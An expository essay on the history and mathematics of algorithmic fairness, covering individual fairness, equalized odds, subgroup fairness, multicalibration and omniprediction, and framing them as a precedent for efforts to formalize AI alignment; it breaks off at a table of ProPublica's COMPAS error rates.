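# Algorithmic fairness as a precedent for theorists taking up AI alignment

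## How fairness became a subject for theoretical computer science

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people justly and how to build systems that do. These decisions include who gets a loan, whose job application a recruiter reads and which defendants wait for trial in jail. The field was about 15 years old in 2024, according to *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a review of its literature. Theoretical computer scientists, who prove theorems about computation, joined it near the start. They formalized fairness, as their colleagues had earlier formalized secrecy and randomness, by replacing an informal concept with a mathematical definition they could prove things about.

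Some theorists now want to do the same for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what the people they serve intend or value. People disagree about what they value, they often cannot spell out what they intend, and a system that follows an instruction to the letter may still miss what its author wanted. So a mathematician who turns to alignment starts without an agreed definition, as the fairness theorists did. Fairness research has since produced definitions, theorems and deployed systems, and has drawn a good deal of criticism, which makes it a natural place to study the benefits and drawbacks of formalization.

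### What learning theory takes as given

Learning theory is the branch of computer science and statistics that proves what a program can learn from data, how much data and computation it needs, and how large its error can be. A small example shows the usual form of its results. A bank wants a rule for predicting which borrowers will default. It has a million candidate rules, at least one of which never errs, and it adopts one that agrees with all its past cases. Could that rule still predict badly for new borrowers?

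A rule that errs on more than 5% of borrowers agrees with all *n* randomly drawn cases with probability at most 0.95ⁿ. There are at most a million such rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with every case is at most 1,000,000 × 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 1% with 360 cases. In general, (1/ε) ln(N/δ) cases suffice for N rules, an error of ε and a failure probability of δ. This formula slightly overestimates the number needed, giving 369 here. Because the number of cases grows with the logarithm of N, the bank needs only about 135 more cases for a list of rules a thousand times longer. Theorists call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

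The calculation depends on what counts as an error, which the theorist never had to argue about. A rule errs when its prediction differs from the recorded outcome. This definition is mostly harmless for loan defaults, but not for crime. Chouldechova and Roth (2020) explain in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that courts want to know who will commit another crime, while the data record whom the police arrest, and there is reason to think that drug arrests in particular skew toward heavily policed minority populations. The bound holds equally well for arrests and for crimes, so a court that wanted a prediction of crime gets an accurate prediction of arrest instead.

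Better data might shrink that problem, but even if the court had perfect records of every crime, people would still disagree about how a fair system should distribute its mistakes. Chouldechova and Roth, writing after a decade of work on fairness, put "What should fairness mean?" first in their list of basic open questions. They also describe a PAC-style theorem showing that a rule that is approximately fair on a sample stays approximately fair on new people from the same population. The theorem assumes a known measure of which people are alike. They note that results of this sort assume somebody has already defined fairness perfectly. Learning theory can be applied once that definition exists, but the definition has to come from outside the theory.

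### The vocabulary of errors

A risk score is a model's estimate of a person's probability of an outcome, such as rearrest. To act on the score, an institution picks a threshold and flags everyone above it. In an invented example, a court scores 1,000 defendants, releases them all and waits two years.

| | Rearrest | No rearrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 210 | 140 | 350 |
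| Not flagged | 90 | 560 | 650 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome: 300 of 1,000, or 30%. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model correctly flags, 210 of 300, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it wrongly flags, 140 of 700, or 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome, 210 of 350, or 60%. (Real courts never see the whole table, since a court learns whether someone reoffends only if it lets them out.)

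The 140 people in the top row who were not rearrested were wrongly flagged. They make up 20% of all defendants who were not rearrested, so a defendant who will not be rearrested has a 20% chance of being flagged. They also make up 40% of all flagged defendants, so a judge who sees a flagged defendant faces a 40% chance that the flag is wrong.

Most mathematical definitions of fairness require that some rate match across tables like this one, each drawn up for a different group, such as Black and white defendants. Chouldechova and Roth list the popular choices as the share of people classified as positive, the false positive and false negative rates, and the positive predictive value. Choosing among them means deciding whose complaint counts, and the dispute that broke out in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, was largely about that choice.

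### The meetings of 2010 and the first paper

Data mining researchers studied fairness before theorists did. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) traces awareness of bias in data-driven systems to that community and to even older concerns about computer systems. According to *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017), data mining researchers worked on finding discriminatory patterns in data and on adjusting algorithms so that their outputs satisfied a fairness constraint. They aimed to satisfy rules set by law, which spared them much of the trouble that theorists later had.

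In the summer of 2010 Richard Zemel and Toniann Pitassi, of the University of Toronto, visited Cynthia Dwork at Microsoft Research's laboratory in Silicon Valley. Dwork had invented differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing findings from a database while hiding whether any particular person is in it. Two more computer scientists, Omer Reingold and Moritz Hardt, joined the discussions. In *Learning Fair Representations*, the slides of an award lecture, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2023) recall that the group talked for many hours, read some philosophy and economics, and "Struggled mightily with definition". Dwork took up the subject partly for variety. She told Quanta Magazine, in the interview *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), that she had enjoyed the social mission of the privacy work and wanted another problem that had one. The interview dates her interest to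 2011.

Dwork's group rejected the obvious definition of fairness, which was to delete the field that records a person's race or sex, because other fields often encode the same information. Deleting the field can also do harm. Dwork's example for Quanta Magazine was a minority whose smart students go into mathematics and a majority whose smart students go into finance. A crude classifier that looks for finance students will be fairly accurate overall, because the majority is so much larger, but it will pass over the best of the minority. A classifier that uses each student's group is both fairer and more accurate. Dwork's group also rejected equal rates of favourable decisions as a sufficient test, since a vendor can meet it while treating individuals outrageously.

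In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) defined fairness as treating people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. They left the measure of similarity to others. A regulator might impose it, or a civil rights organization might propose it. Once the measure is chosen, a computer can find the most profitable policy that satisfies the definition. Their motivating case came from an August 2010 Wall Street Journal article about an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups, which Capital One then used to decide which credit card to show each visitor. They were worried about steering, the illegal practice of guiding minority customers toward worse credit.

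Dwork and colleagues left the similarity measure unspecified and acknowledged that justifying access to one was among the most challenging parts of their framework. Five years later Dwork told Quanta Magazine, "I don't think humans can agree on who should be treated similarly to whom." She proposed making the measure public and letting people argue over it. This has some merit, because a disagreement that used to be hidden in a bank's software now has a definite place in the mathematics, where outsiders could in principle inspect it. But the theorists had formalized nearly everything except the part in dispute, and in 2020 Chouldechova and Roth still found it unclear whether definitions of this family could be made practical.

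The choice of definition also depended partly on the tools available. The new condition turned out to generalize differential privacy, with people in place of databases, so the theorists could start quickly by reusing proof techniques from the older subject. This may also have drawn them toward the kind of fairness most like privacy, though they evidently considered other kinds at the 2010 meetings.

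### From one workshop proposal to two conferences

Hardt, Zemel and Solon Barocas proposed a workshop on fairness for the 2012 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They wanted to bring together computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and policy people, and their list of invited speakers included the data miners Toon Calders and Dino Pedreschi. One of their hopes was to find methods that would give existing anti-discrimination law more precise effect. Zemel and colleagues quote a response from a "Workshop Chair", apparently the conference's, whose major concern was how large an audience the workshop would attract.

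By 2014 algorithmic fairness had an audience. That year a White House review of "big data" warned that automated decisions could discriminate even where nobody intended it, and called for more technical expertise to prevent this. Barocas and Hardt presented their workshop as a response to that call. Its NeurIPS abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, includes the question "What are meaningful formal fairness properties?" The workshop (FAT/ML) met in Montreal on 12 December 2014. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2014) reported a large, mixed crowd. She had left her job in 2011 to work on these questions, and as far as she knew, nobody else was thinking about them.

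The day also included work beyond formal definitions. Michael Tschantz presented an experiment in which fake male users of Google saw far more ads for $200,000 jobs than fake female users did, although the advertisers were actually selling career coaching and the cause of the difference was unclear. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed using encrypted records to prove that an institution had applied the same algorithm to everyone. David Robinson and Harlan Yu described their work with civil rights groups in Washington. It is hard to say how much the theorists contributed to this turnout. Their first paper had come out three years earlier, but the White House report was only seven months old, and the organizers led with the report.

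FAT/ML ran for five years and held its fifth meeting in Stockholm in July 2018. It had already led to a conference, now called FAccT, which first met at New York University's law school in February 2018. The organizers announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and expected more than 450 people (FAccT, 2018). The committee gave one best-paper award to a mathematical analysis of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy and another to a case study of risk prediction at a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For its 2027 meeting, FAccT still invites legal, philosophical and sociological research along with algorithmic and theoretical work.

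Theorists then set up a venue of their own. In *FORC*, Roth (2019) announced the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing as a forum for mathematical research on computation and society. The first meeting took place online in June 2020, with 17 accepted papers. In the preface to *1st Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing* (2020), Roth argued that the usual objection, that definitions of norms such as privacy and fairness are hard to get right, is the reason the subject needs strong theory. Theorists can work out what a definition implies, whether any algorithm can satisfy it, and what must be given up to satisfy it. This is the best short case the field has produced for formalizing a value. Roth assumes, however, that a definition with known consequences is better than none, which critics of the field later disputed.

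Dwork, Pitassi and Reingold all sit on FORC's steering committee. The *7th Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing* (2026) has 22 papers, chosen from 45 submissions. Ten of the titles contain the word "private" or "privacy" and only three contain "fair" in any form. One year's titles are a crude measure, but they fit a simple explanation, which is that theorists still lack a definition of fairness as widely accepted as the definition of privacy they use to prove results.

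The field succeeded as an institution. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, gave its *Test-of-Time Award* (2023) to a 2013 paper on fairness by Zemel, Pitassi, Dwork and two colleagues, for its part in creating a "well established subfield". In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Algorithmic Fairness*, Hardt's department says the field has produced thousands of papers. Neither ICML nor the department is a neutral judge, and a count of papers measures only attention. In March 2018, about 50 experts met in Philadelphia to assess the field, and Chouldechova and Roth's report from the meeting described understanding of the basic questions as still in its infancy.

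### What a precedent can show

Even if the history of fairness shows a pattern, such as researchers settling on whichever definition is easiest to compute, it is only weak evidence that the same will happen in alignment. Psychologists and others who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s also wrote mathematical definitions of fairness, which gives us a second case. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) recovered this history for computer scientists in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. But two cases are too few to show how common such a pattern is. If half of all attempts to formalize a value showed it, two attempts picked at random would both show it one time in four. If only 22% did, both would still show it about one time in twenty.

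These two examples are not a random sample. They are also not fully independent, since both concern fairness and both took much of their urgency from American civil rights law. Fairness also comes to mind as a precedent partly because it grew so large, whereas an attempt to formalize some other value that ended after three papers would have left no conference to study.

A single case can still show why one step led to the next. The 2011 definition left the disputed part of fairness as an input, so whoever supplied the input decided the value question. This reasoning does not depend on how often theorists have done this, so it also applies to alignment wherever a theorist leaves the disputed part of a value as an input. It is harder to say how much of this history the theorists caused. Data miners were already working on fairness by 2010, and governments grew alarmed for their own reasons,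 so part of the gain and part of the damage would probably have come without the theorists.

How far a fairness finding applies to alignment also depends on the kind of finding. A theorem about false positive rates holds for any yes-or-no prediction that meets its premises, whether or not the prediction is about people, so it can apply to an alignment problem only if that problem has groups, recorded outcomes and base rates. Experimental results are harder to generalize. The 2013 paper tested its method on 1,000 credit records, 45,222 income records and 147,473 health records, and such results give little ground for predictions about a system that writes software or holds conversations, unless the same cause is at work in both. How companies and courts used fairness metrics depended on anti-discrimination law that was nearly half a century old when theorists took up fairness, whereas the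 law on what AI systems may pursue is far newer. A philosophical objection applies to alignment only if its argument still holds there. If a definition of fairness fails because it leaves out the institution that uses the algorithm, a definition of alignment fails in the same way only if it leaves out the same thing and the omission matters as much.

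## The definitions theorists wrote and the algorithms that satisfy them

Computer scientists have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness over the last decade and have not agreed on one. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of notes for a Harvard course, de Raaij (2026) argues that the disagreement confuses practitioners and slows the use of fairness methods. Theorists have still found algorithms that provably satisfy many of the definitions. Individual fairness, equalized odds and multicalibration are good cases to study because each shows what the algorithm achieves and what someone outside the theory still has to supply.

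### Individual fairness

Under the 2011 definition, a decision may be partly random. A classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes, for example an 80% chance of a loan and a 20% chance of a refusal. Dwork and colleagues call the classifier fair if every pair of people x and y satisfies

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

The right side, d(x, y), measures how different the two people are for the task at hand, and D on the left measures how differently the classifier treats them. One choice for D is total variation distance, ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, where the sum runs over the outcomes a. With only two outcomes, this is the difference between the two people's chances of a loan. If d(x, y) is 0.1 and x has an 80% chance, y must have a chance between 70% and 90%.

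The randomness matters because a rule without it has to draw a line somewhere, and the applicants just above and just below the line will be similar people with opposite results. Eleven applicants who each stand 0.1 from the next can instead have chances of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. (Whether the applicants would accept a coin flip as fair is another matter.)

Many classifiers satisfy the condition, including one that rejects everyone. To choose among them, the lender states how much it loses from each outcome for each person, and a computer minimizes the expected loss subject to the condition. This is a linear program because the expected loss and the constraints are both linear in the unknown probabilities. Its size grows only polynomially with the number of people and outcomes, although a thousand applicants make 499,500 pairs to compare.

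Suppose a lender wants to accept Ann and refuse Ben, who are 0.1 apart. It loses 1 unit if it refuses Ann and 3 units if it accepts Ben. If Ben's chance of a loan is b, Ann's can be at most b + 0.1, so the expected loss is at least (0.9 − b) + 3b, which is smallest when b is zero. The optimal fair rule therefore gives Ann a 10% chance and Ben none. Without the condition, Ann would have been certain to get her loan and Ben would still have been refused, so the condition hurts Ann without helping Ben. It limits how differently the lender can treat two people but doesn't require the lender to treat either of them well.

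Statistical parity, which requires each group to receive the favourable decision at the same rate, would have been much simpler, since it needs no measure of similarity. Dwork and colleagues objected that it leaves open which members of a group get the favourable decision. An employer who wants to discriminate can choose unqualified minority candidates and later cite their failure as a reason to choose no more of them. Dwork and colleagues had heard of a milder version, in which auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates and pay less attention to whether it invited the best ones. An advertiser can exploit the same gap by showing an ad to minority members who are likely to want the product and to an equal share of majority members who are not. The ad satisfies parity, but most of the people who click on it will belong to the minority. De Raaij's notes contain an extreme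 case, a classifier that is right about every member of one group and wrong about every member of the other. If half of each group is qualified, it satisfies parity exactly.

Individual fairness guarantees parity only when the two groups are already alike. Dwork and colleagues proved that, for total variation distance and a metric with distances of at most 1, the largest gap in approval rates the condition permits equals the Earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move to turn it into the other. If members of two equally large groups can be paired one-to-one at distance 0.05, approval rates can differ by at most five percentage points. But if the metric follows credit scores and one group's scores are much lower, nearly all of that group can end up with the worse offer. A hostile lender could then make that offer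 insulting to drive the group away, and still satisfy individual fairness.

They proposed a compromise for such cases, called fair affirmative action. It enforces parity between the groups and similar treatment of similar people within each group. For pairs with one person from each group, it relaxes the similar-treatment condition but keeps violations small on average. They also considered changing d, on the view that a measured difference between two people may reflect unequal access to resources and hide undeveloped potential. People who accept that view would choose a different metric from people who reject it, and the linear program would work with either.

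Dwork and colleagues suggested several sources for the metric d. Credit scores already act as a crude metric, and a cardiology project was measuring which patients resemble each other so that doctors could see how colleagues had treated similar cases. They also imagined paying an expert panel to judge selected pairs of people, and asked how few judgements would be enough to approximate the whole metric. De Raaij suggests asking random people instead and learning a metric from their answers.

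Later theorists reduced how much of d anyone has to know. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) gives an algorithm that sees d only for a sample of pairs. No algorithm can guarantee fairness for every pair from such a sample, so its algorithm guarantees something weaker. As Chouldechova and Roth paraphrase it, if the people in two groups are similar on average, the algorithm treats them similarly on average, and this holds for an enormous collection of groups at once. They also describe an algorithm that relies on a judge who can recognize an unfair decision but cannot say how unfair it is. Both algorithms still require the answers they receive to be based on a correct metric. As of 2020, Chouldechova and Roth listed as an open question what to do when human judges give answers that fit no metric, which seems to be the normal case.

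### Equalized odds

A lender may not have an agreed measure of similarity, but it usually has a record of who repaid. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, used that record in place of a metric. Let Y be 1 for a person who repays, let Ŷ be 1 if the lender predicts repayment and approves the loan, and let G be the person's group. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if

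Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

This condition requires equal true positive rates across groups when y = 1 and equal false positive rates when y = 0. Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which covers only y = 1. In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, but it doesn't restrict how the lender treats people who would default.

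A classifier that never errs always satisfies equalized odds, which is one of the definition's main attractions. Such a classifier can still violate statistical parity. If half of one group and two thirds of another would repay their loans, a lender that approved exactly those borrowers would approve the two groups at different rates.

The algorithm leaves the trained model alone and changes its decisions afterwards. For each group it needs just two numbers: the probability of approving a person whom the model approved, and the probability of approving a person whom the model refused. Two groups make four unknowns, and the best choice is the solution of a small linear program. Suppose the model starts with these error rates:

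| | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, original | 20% | 80% |
| Group B, original | 30% | 70% |
| Group A, adjusted | 30% | 70% |
| Group B, adjusted | 30% | 70% |

The lender produces the adjusted figures by randomizing some decisions for A and leaving those for B unchanged. For each member of A, it keeps the model's decision with probability 2/3, approves at random with probability 1/6 and refuses at random with probability 1/6. The false positive rate for A becomes 2/3 × 20% + 1/6 = 30%, and the true positive rate becomes 2/3 × 80% + 1/6 = 70%. Out of every 100 members of A who would repay, ten more are now refused a loan, and out of every 100 who would default, ten more get one.

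The lender cannot bring B up to A's rates this way because coin flips carry no information about who will repay. By mixing the model's decisions with their opposites and with blanket approval or refusal, the lender can reach any pair of rates for B inside the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (30%, 70%), (70%, 30%) and (100%, 100%), but A's original rates lie outside it. The best rates both groups can reach are B's original ones, unless one kind of error costs far more than the other. In that case, the cheapest way to equalize the rates is to approve everybody or nobody.

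If the model produces a score, the lender can do better by choosing a threshold for each group. Each threshold gives a pair of error rates, and these pairs form a curve for each group. Equalized odds confines the lender to points that lie under every group's curve, so the worst-served group limits how well the lender can do for every group. Equal opportunity is easier to reach because it needs only one threshold per group and no random decisions. It also lets the lender choose who bears the burden. In the example above, where there are only yes-or-no predictions, the lender could refuse one in eight of the approved members of A, which lowers A's true positive rate to 70%. Or it could approve a third of the refused members of B, which raises B's true positive rate to 80% and its false positive rate to 53%. The lender would choose between these options based on its own costs.

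Hardt and colleagues saw the loss of accuracy as an advantage. When a lender predicts badly for B, the harm normally falls on the members of B. Under equalized odds the lender also loses money, through worse decisions about A, and it can recover its profit by collecting better data about B. The argument is reasonable where better data exist and the lender can afford them. If B's repayments are simply harder to predict, the incentive cannot improve the predictions, and the rule also harms the creditworthy members of A who lose loans because of it.

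They also proved that if the original score is close to the best possible one, the best classifier obtained by adjusting it performs almost as well as any classifier that satisfies equalized odds. Training a fair model from scratch would then gain little, which made the method easy to recommend to an institution that did not want to rebuild its software.

The definition assumes the record Y is accurate, which causes the problem already illustrated by arrest data. It also generally conflicts with calibration, the requirement that a score mean the same thing in every group. Hardt and colleagues themselves proved that it can miss the reason for a disparity. They called a test oblivious if it uses only the joint statistics of outcomes, groups and predictions, and constructed two scenarios that no oblivious test can tell apart.

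In one scenario, the lender has a feature, such as an applicant's financial activity, that relates to group membership only through repayment. The lender combines this feature with the applicant's group to get a more accurate score, which looks like profiling. In the other scenario, repayment depends only on wealth, wealth differs between the groups, and the lender scores people by wealth alone. The joint statistics are identical, so imposing equalized odds has the same statistical effect in both. But in the first scenario it removes the profiling, while in the second it introduces a correction for group membership into a score that never used it. Many people would welcome one of these changes and object to the other. Telling them apart requires knowing what the features mean and what causes what, which the definition omits by design.

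### Subgroup fairness

Equalized odds protects only the groups someone has listed, and a model can be fair to each listed group but unfair to people who belong to two of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that approves only Black men and white women in a population split evenly and independently by race and gender.

| Approval rate | Men | Women | All |
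|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares approval rates by race and then by gender finds 50% for every group, even though the classifier approves no Black women. If repayment is independent of race and gender, the classifier also passes the same two checks for equal opportunity. Kearns and colleagues report that standard methods produced similar violations on real data.

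The remedy is to check subgroups, but not every possible one, because every imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong, and no one can list those people in advance. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a class of subgroups that simple rules can describe, such as every combination of the protected attributes. For statistical parity, they measure the gap |Pr(Ŷ = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | g)| between the overall approval rate and the rate in each subgroup g, along with g's share of the population.

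Twenty yes-or-no attributes already define about a million combinations. The main obstacle is computing time rather than data, because the number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, as it did with the bank's candidate rules. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a violation is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning. Agnostic learning drops the bank example's assumption that at least one candidate rule never errs. Its weak form asks only for a rule that does noticeably better than chance, provided that the class contains one. Theorists believe that this problem is intractable in the worst case even for very simple classes, so no fast auditing method is likely to work on every data set.

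Practitioners routinely fit models that are hard to fit in theory, and the equivalence means that a method such as logistic regression, if it succeeds at the learning problem on a particular data set, will also find the violations there. An auditor whose method finds no violations still can't be sure that none exist. Kearns and colleagues then described training as a game between a Learner, who proposes classifiers, and an Auditor, who picks the subgroup that the current proposal treats worst. When neither player can improve, the Learner has the most accurate fair mixture of classifiers. They gave one algorithm that provably gets close to this point in a polynomial number of steps, and a simpler one, used in their experiments, that is guaranteed to reach it only in the limit.

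### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues independently applied the idea to risk scores at about the same time, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). A score is calibrated within a group if, among the members with score v, a fraction v have the outcome. Calibration can hide large differences within the group. Suppose half of a group S will certainly repay and half will certainly default, and the lender gives every member a score of 0.5. The score is perfectly calibrated on S but useless to the members who would repay.

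Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore required calibration on every subgroup in a large collection C. Write p\*ᵢ for person i's true probability of the outcome, and Sᵥ for the members of S with score v. A predictor is α-multicalibrated if, for every S in C and every v,

|v − average of p\*ᵢ over Sᵥ| ≤ α,

except that a fraction α of each subgroup may fall outside the guarantee. The subgroups may overlap, and they need not mention race, sex or any other sensitive attribute. If C contains every subgroup that a small decision tree can pick out, then nobody can use a small decision tree to find a sizeable subgroup whose scores are consistently too low.

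The algorithm finds errors and corrects them:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. Look for a subgroup S and a score v where the average outcome differs from v by more than α.
3. Shift the scores of the people in that cell by the size of the gap.
4. Repeat until no such cell is left.

In the example, let S have 100 members out of a population of 1,000, and add to C the subgroup of 50 who will repay. Their average outcome is 1 but their score is 0.5, so the algorithm raises their scores to 1. The members of S who still have a score of 0.5 are the 50 who will default. Their average outcome is 0, so the algorithm finds a second gap, this time in S itself, and lowers their scores to 0. It has separated the two halves of S even though C contained no subgroup for those who will default.

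The process has to stop because each correction reduces the squared error, the average of (score − p\*)² over the whole population. If a cell holds a share m of the population and its scores are off by Δ on average, then shifting them by Δ reduces the squared error by exactly mΔ². In the example, each of the two corrections removes 0.05 × 0.5² = 0.0125. If every cell holds at least a share γ of the population and the algorithm corrects only gaps above α, each round removes more than γα². The squared error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so the algorithm stops within 1/(γα²) rounds. With α = 0.1 and cells of at least 1% of the population, the limit is 10,000 rounds. (Starting everyone at 0.5 cuts it to 2,500, since the error is then at most 0.25.)

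Here γ is the smallest share of the population in any cell, where a cell is the members of a subgroup who have the same score. If γ is instead the share in the smallest subgroup, the bound gets worse, because a subgroup's members are spread over many scores. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues group scores into narrow bands and ignore bands that contain almost nobody. With bands of width α, a cell can be as small as α²γ, and the bound becomes 1/(γα⁴). The finished predictor is correspondingly compact, because it only has to store the list of corrections.

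In practice, the lender sees outcomes but not p\*, so it has to estimate each average from a sample. Each correction also changes the cells it will check next, and an algorithm that keeps reusing the same sample can overfit it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues solved this with differential privacy. They add noise to each estimate so that no single person's record affects the answers much, which makes the conclusions hold for people outside the sample. Finding a bad cell, like auditing, is as hard as weak agnostic learning.

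In the equalized odds example the lender gave up accuracy on group A to match group B, which multicalibration doesn't require. A lender can start from any predictor, run the corrections and end up with a squared error at most 6α higher, and if the corrections change the scores substantially, the result is more accurate than the original. This is probably the main reason theorists liked the definition so much, but one has to accept that accuracy is the right target. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argued for this with an invented forecast, made a year ahead, that gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecast is excellent, but the first city's mayor could complain that her sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's. Her complaint would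 be valid if fairness meant equal error rates, even though nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

If members of a group S earn less because of past discrimination, a perfectly accurate prediction of whether they will repay a loan will pass that disadvantage on. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledged this. They aimed to prevent only the discrimination that arises while an algorithm learns from data, and they accepted that some settings may call for a deliberate correction. Multicalibration also guarantees little if the data describe people too crudely. If a lender knows only whether each applicant belongs to S, neither the lender nor an auditor can identify the qualified members of S.

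Somebody also has to choose C. Chouldechova and Roth ask whether its subgroups should be defined only by combinations of sensitive attributes, or also by features such as clothing style, which seem innocent until combined with race or gender. A richer C protects more people but requires more data and computation. Choosing C is easier than writing down a whole similarity metric, because a large C can cover groups that nobody has thought of individually. But the guarantee still concerns averages, so it doesn't protect a person as an individual unless a subgroup in C singles them out.

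### What grew out of multicalibration

Theorists soon found uses for multicalibration that had little to do with discrimination. One came from the old problem that nobody can observe a probability. A borrower repays or defaults, and no record can show that her chance of repaying was 70%. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, asked whether anyone could refute a score from the outcomes rather than whether the score was true.

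*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes the basic test for a predictor that gives each person x a score p(x). A "distinguisher", a program that outputs yes or no, receives a randomly drawn person's data and an outcome. The outcome is either the real one or the result of a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability p(x). The predictor passes if, for every distinguisher in a chosen class, the probability of a yes differs by at most ε between the two cases. Cryptographers judge pseudorandom numbers in much the same way.

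Multicalibration then becomes one family of tests. Each test uses a distinguisher that also receives the score and outputs yes when the person belongs to S, has score v and has outcome 1. Its probability of outputting yes on real outcomes differs from its probability on outcomes drawn from the predictor by the share of people who are in S and have score v, multiplied by the gap between v and their average outcome. A predictor that passes every such test can therefore have large gaps only in small groups. Dwork, Kim and colleagues defined a series of stricter versions in which the distinguishers get more and more access to the predictor. They showed how to construct predictors that satisfy every level, and proved that the strictest versions require substantial computation.

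Another offshoot concerns what people do with a prediction. Two lenders use the same data. One loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan, so it should lend only when the probability of repayment is above 80%. The other loses and earns equal amounts and should lend above 50%. Ordinarily each would train a model for its own costs. *Omnipredictors* (2021) proved that a single multicalibrated predictor can serve both. Each lender takes the score p and chooses the action a that minimizes its expected loss,

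(1 − p) ℓ(a, 0) + p ℓ(a, 1),

where ℓ(a, y) is its loss from action a when the outcome is y. Each then does nearly as well as it would have done with the best rule for its own costs in a whole class of competing rules. The theorem covers every loss function that is convex in the action and does not change too abruptly, including losses that nobody had in mind during training.

The proof works one score at a time. Among people who share a score, multicalibration ensures that a competing rule's recommendations are almost unrelated to who repays, since otherwise the rule would have identified a badly scored subgroup. Because the loss is convex, replacing those recommendations with their average therefore raises the expected loss only slightly, if at all. That average is a single action applied to everyone with the score, and the formula above picks the best such action.

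Later work found that omniprediction needs less than full multicalibration. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a stronger theorem that drops the convexity condition and assumes only ordinary calibration and multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy requires the scores to be right on average in each subgroup, but not necessarily at each score level within it. It is much easier to achieve than multicalibration, and *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) lists several algorithms that use this approach.

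The subject was still growing in 2026. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends the result to more than two possible outcomes and shows that the errors in multiaccuracy and calibration add up. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) derives omniprediction from indistinguishability tests, some of which use only the person's data while others use whether the score exceeds a threshold. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) reaches omniprediction and a smoothed form of multicalibration with an algorithm that accesses the data only through a multiaccuracy subroutine. Other researchers adapted the theory to predictions that arrive one at a time, first in *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) and then in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*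 (2026). The 2026 paper calls the step from multicalibration to omniprediction "folklore", five years after its discovery. The references in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) include recent papers from STOC and FOCS, two leading conferences in theoretical computer science. Theorists have also used calibration to build protocols for reaching agreement.

Some of the benefit went to branches of theory that don't study people. In complexity theory, "regularity lemmas" state that any function, however complicated, looks the same as some simple function to observers with limited computing power. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) describes multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability as stronger versions of these lemmas that also give a practical way to construct the simple function, and uses related tools to test properties of large objects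 from small samples. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) proves a lemma that covers a continuous range from multicalibration to older results with applications in cryptography. Multicalibration is the most demanding notion in this range, because its complexity grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes.

It is hard to judge how much of this would have happened without research on fairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit the simplest version of their algorithm, which corrects only subgroup averages, to a 2009 paper on regularity by Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan, so complexity theorists already had part of the idea. But they had apparently not asked for correct averages at every score level as well. That requirement came from thinking about a lender who gives every member of a poor community the same low score,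 and the first proof of omniprediction relied on it. The gains are real but mostly in learning theory and cryptography. An omnipredictor is no more help than the 2011 linear program to a refused applicant who wants to know whether her lender should have corrected for her group's history.

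## The incompatibility theorems and what they do and do not prove

In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS is a commercial tool from Northpointe that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica wrote that such scores help officials decide who goes free at every stage of the criminal justice system, starting with the size of a bond. Its reporters took the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and looked up who reoffended within two years. They counted anyone who scored above 4 as flagged for risk.

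| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

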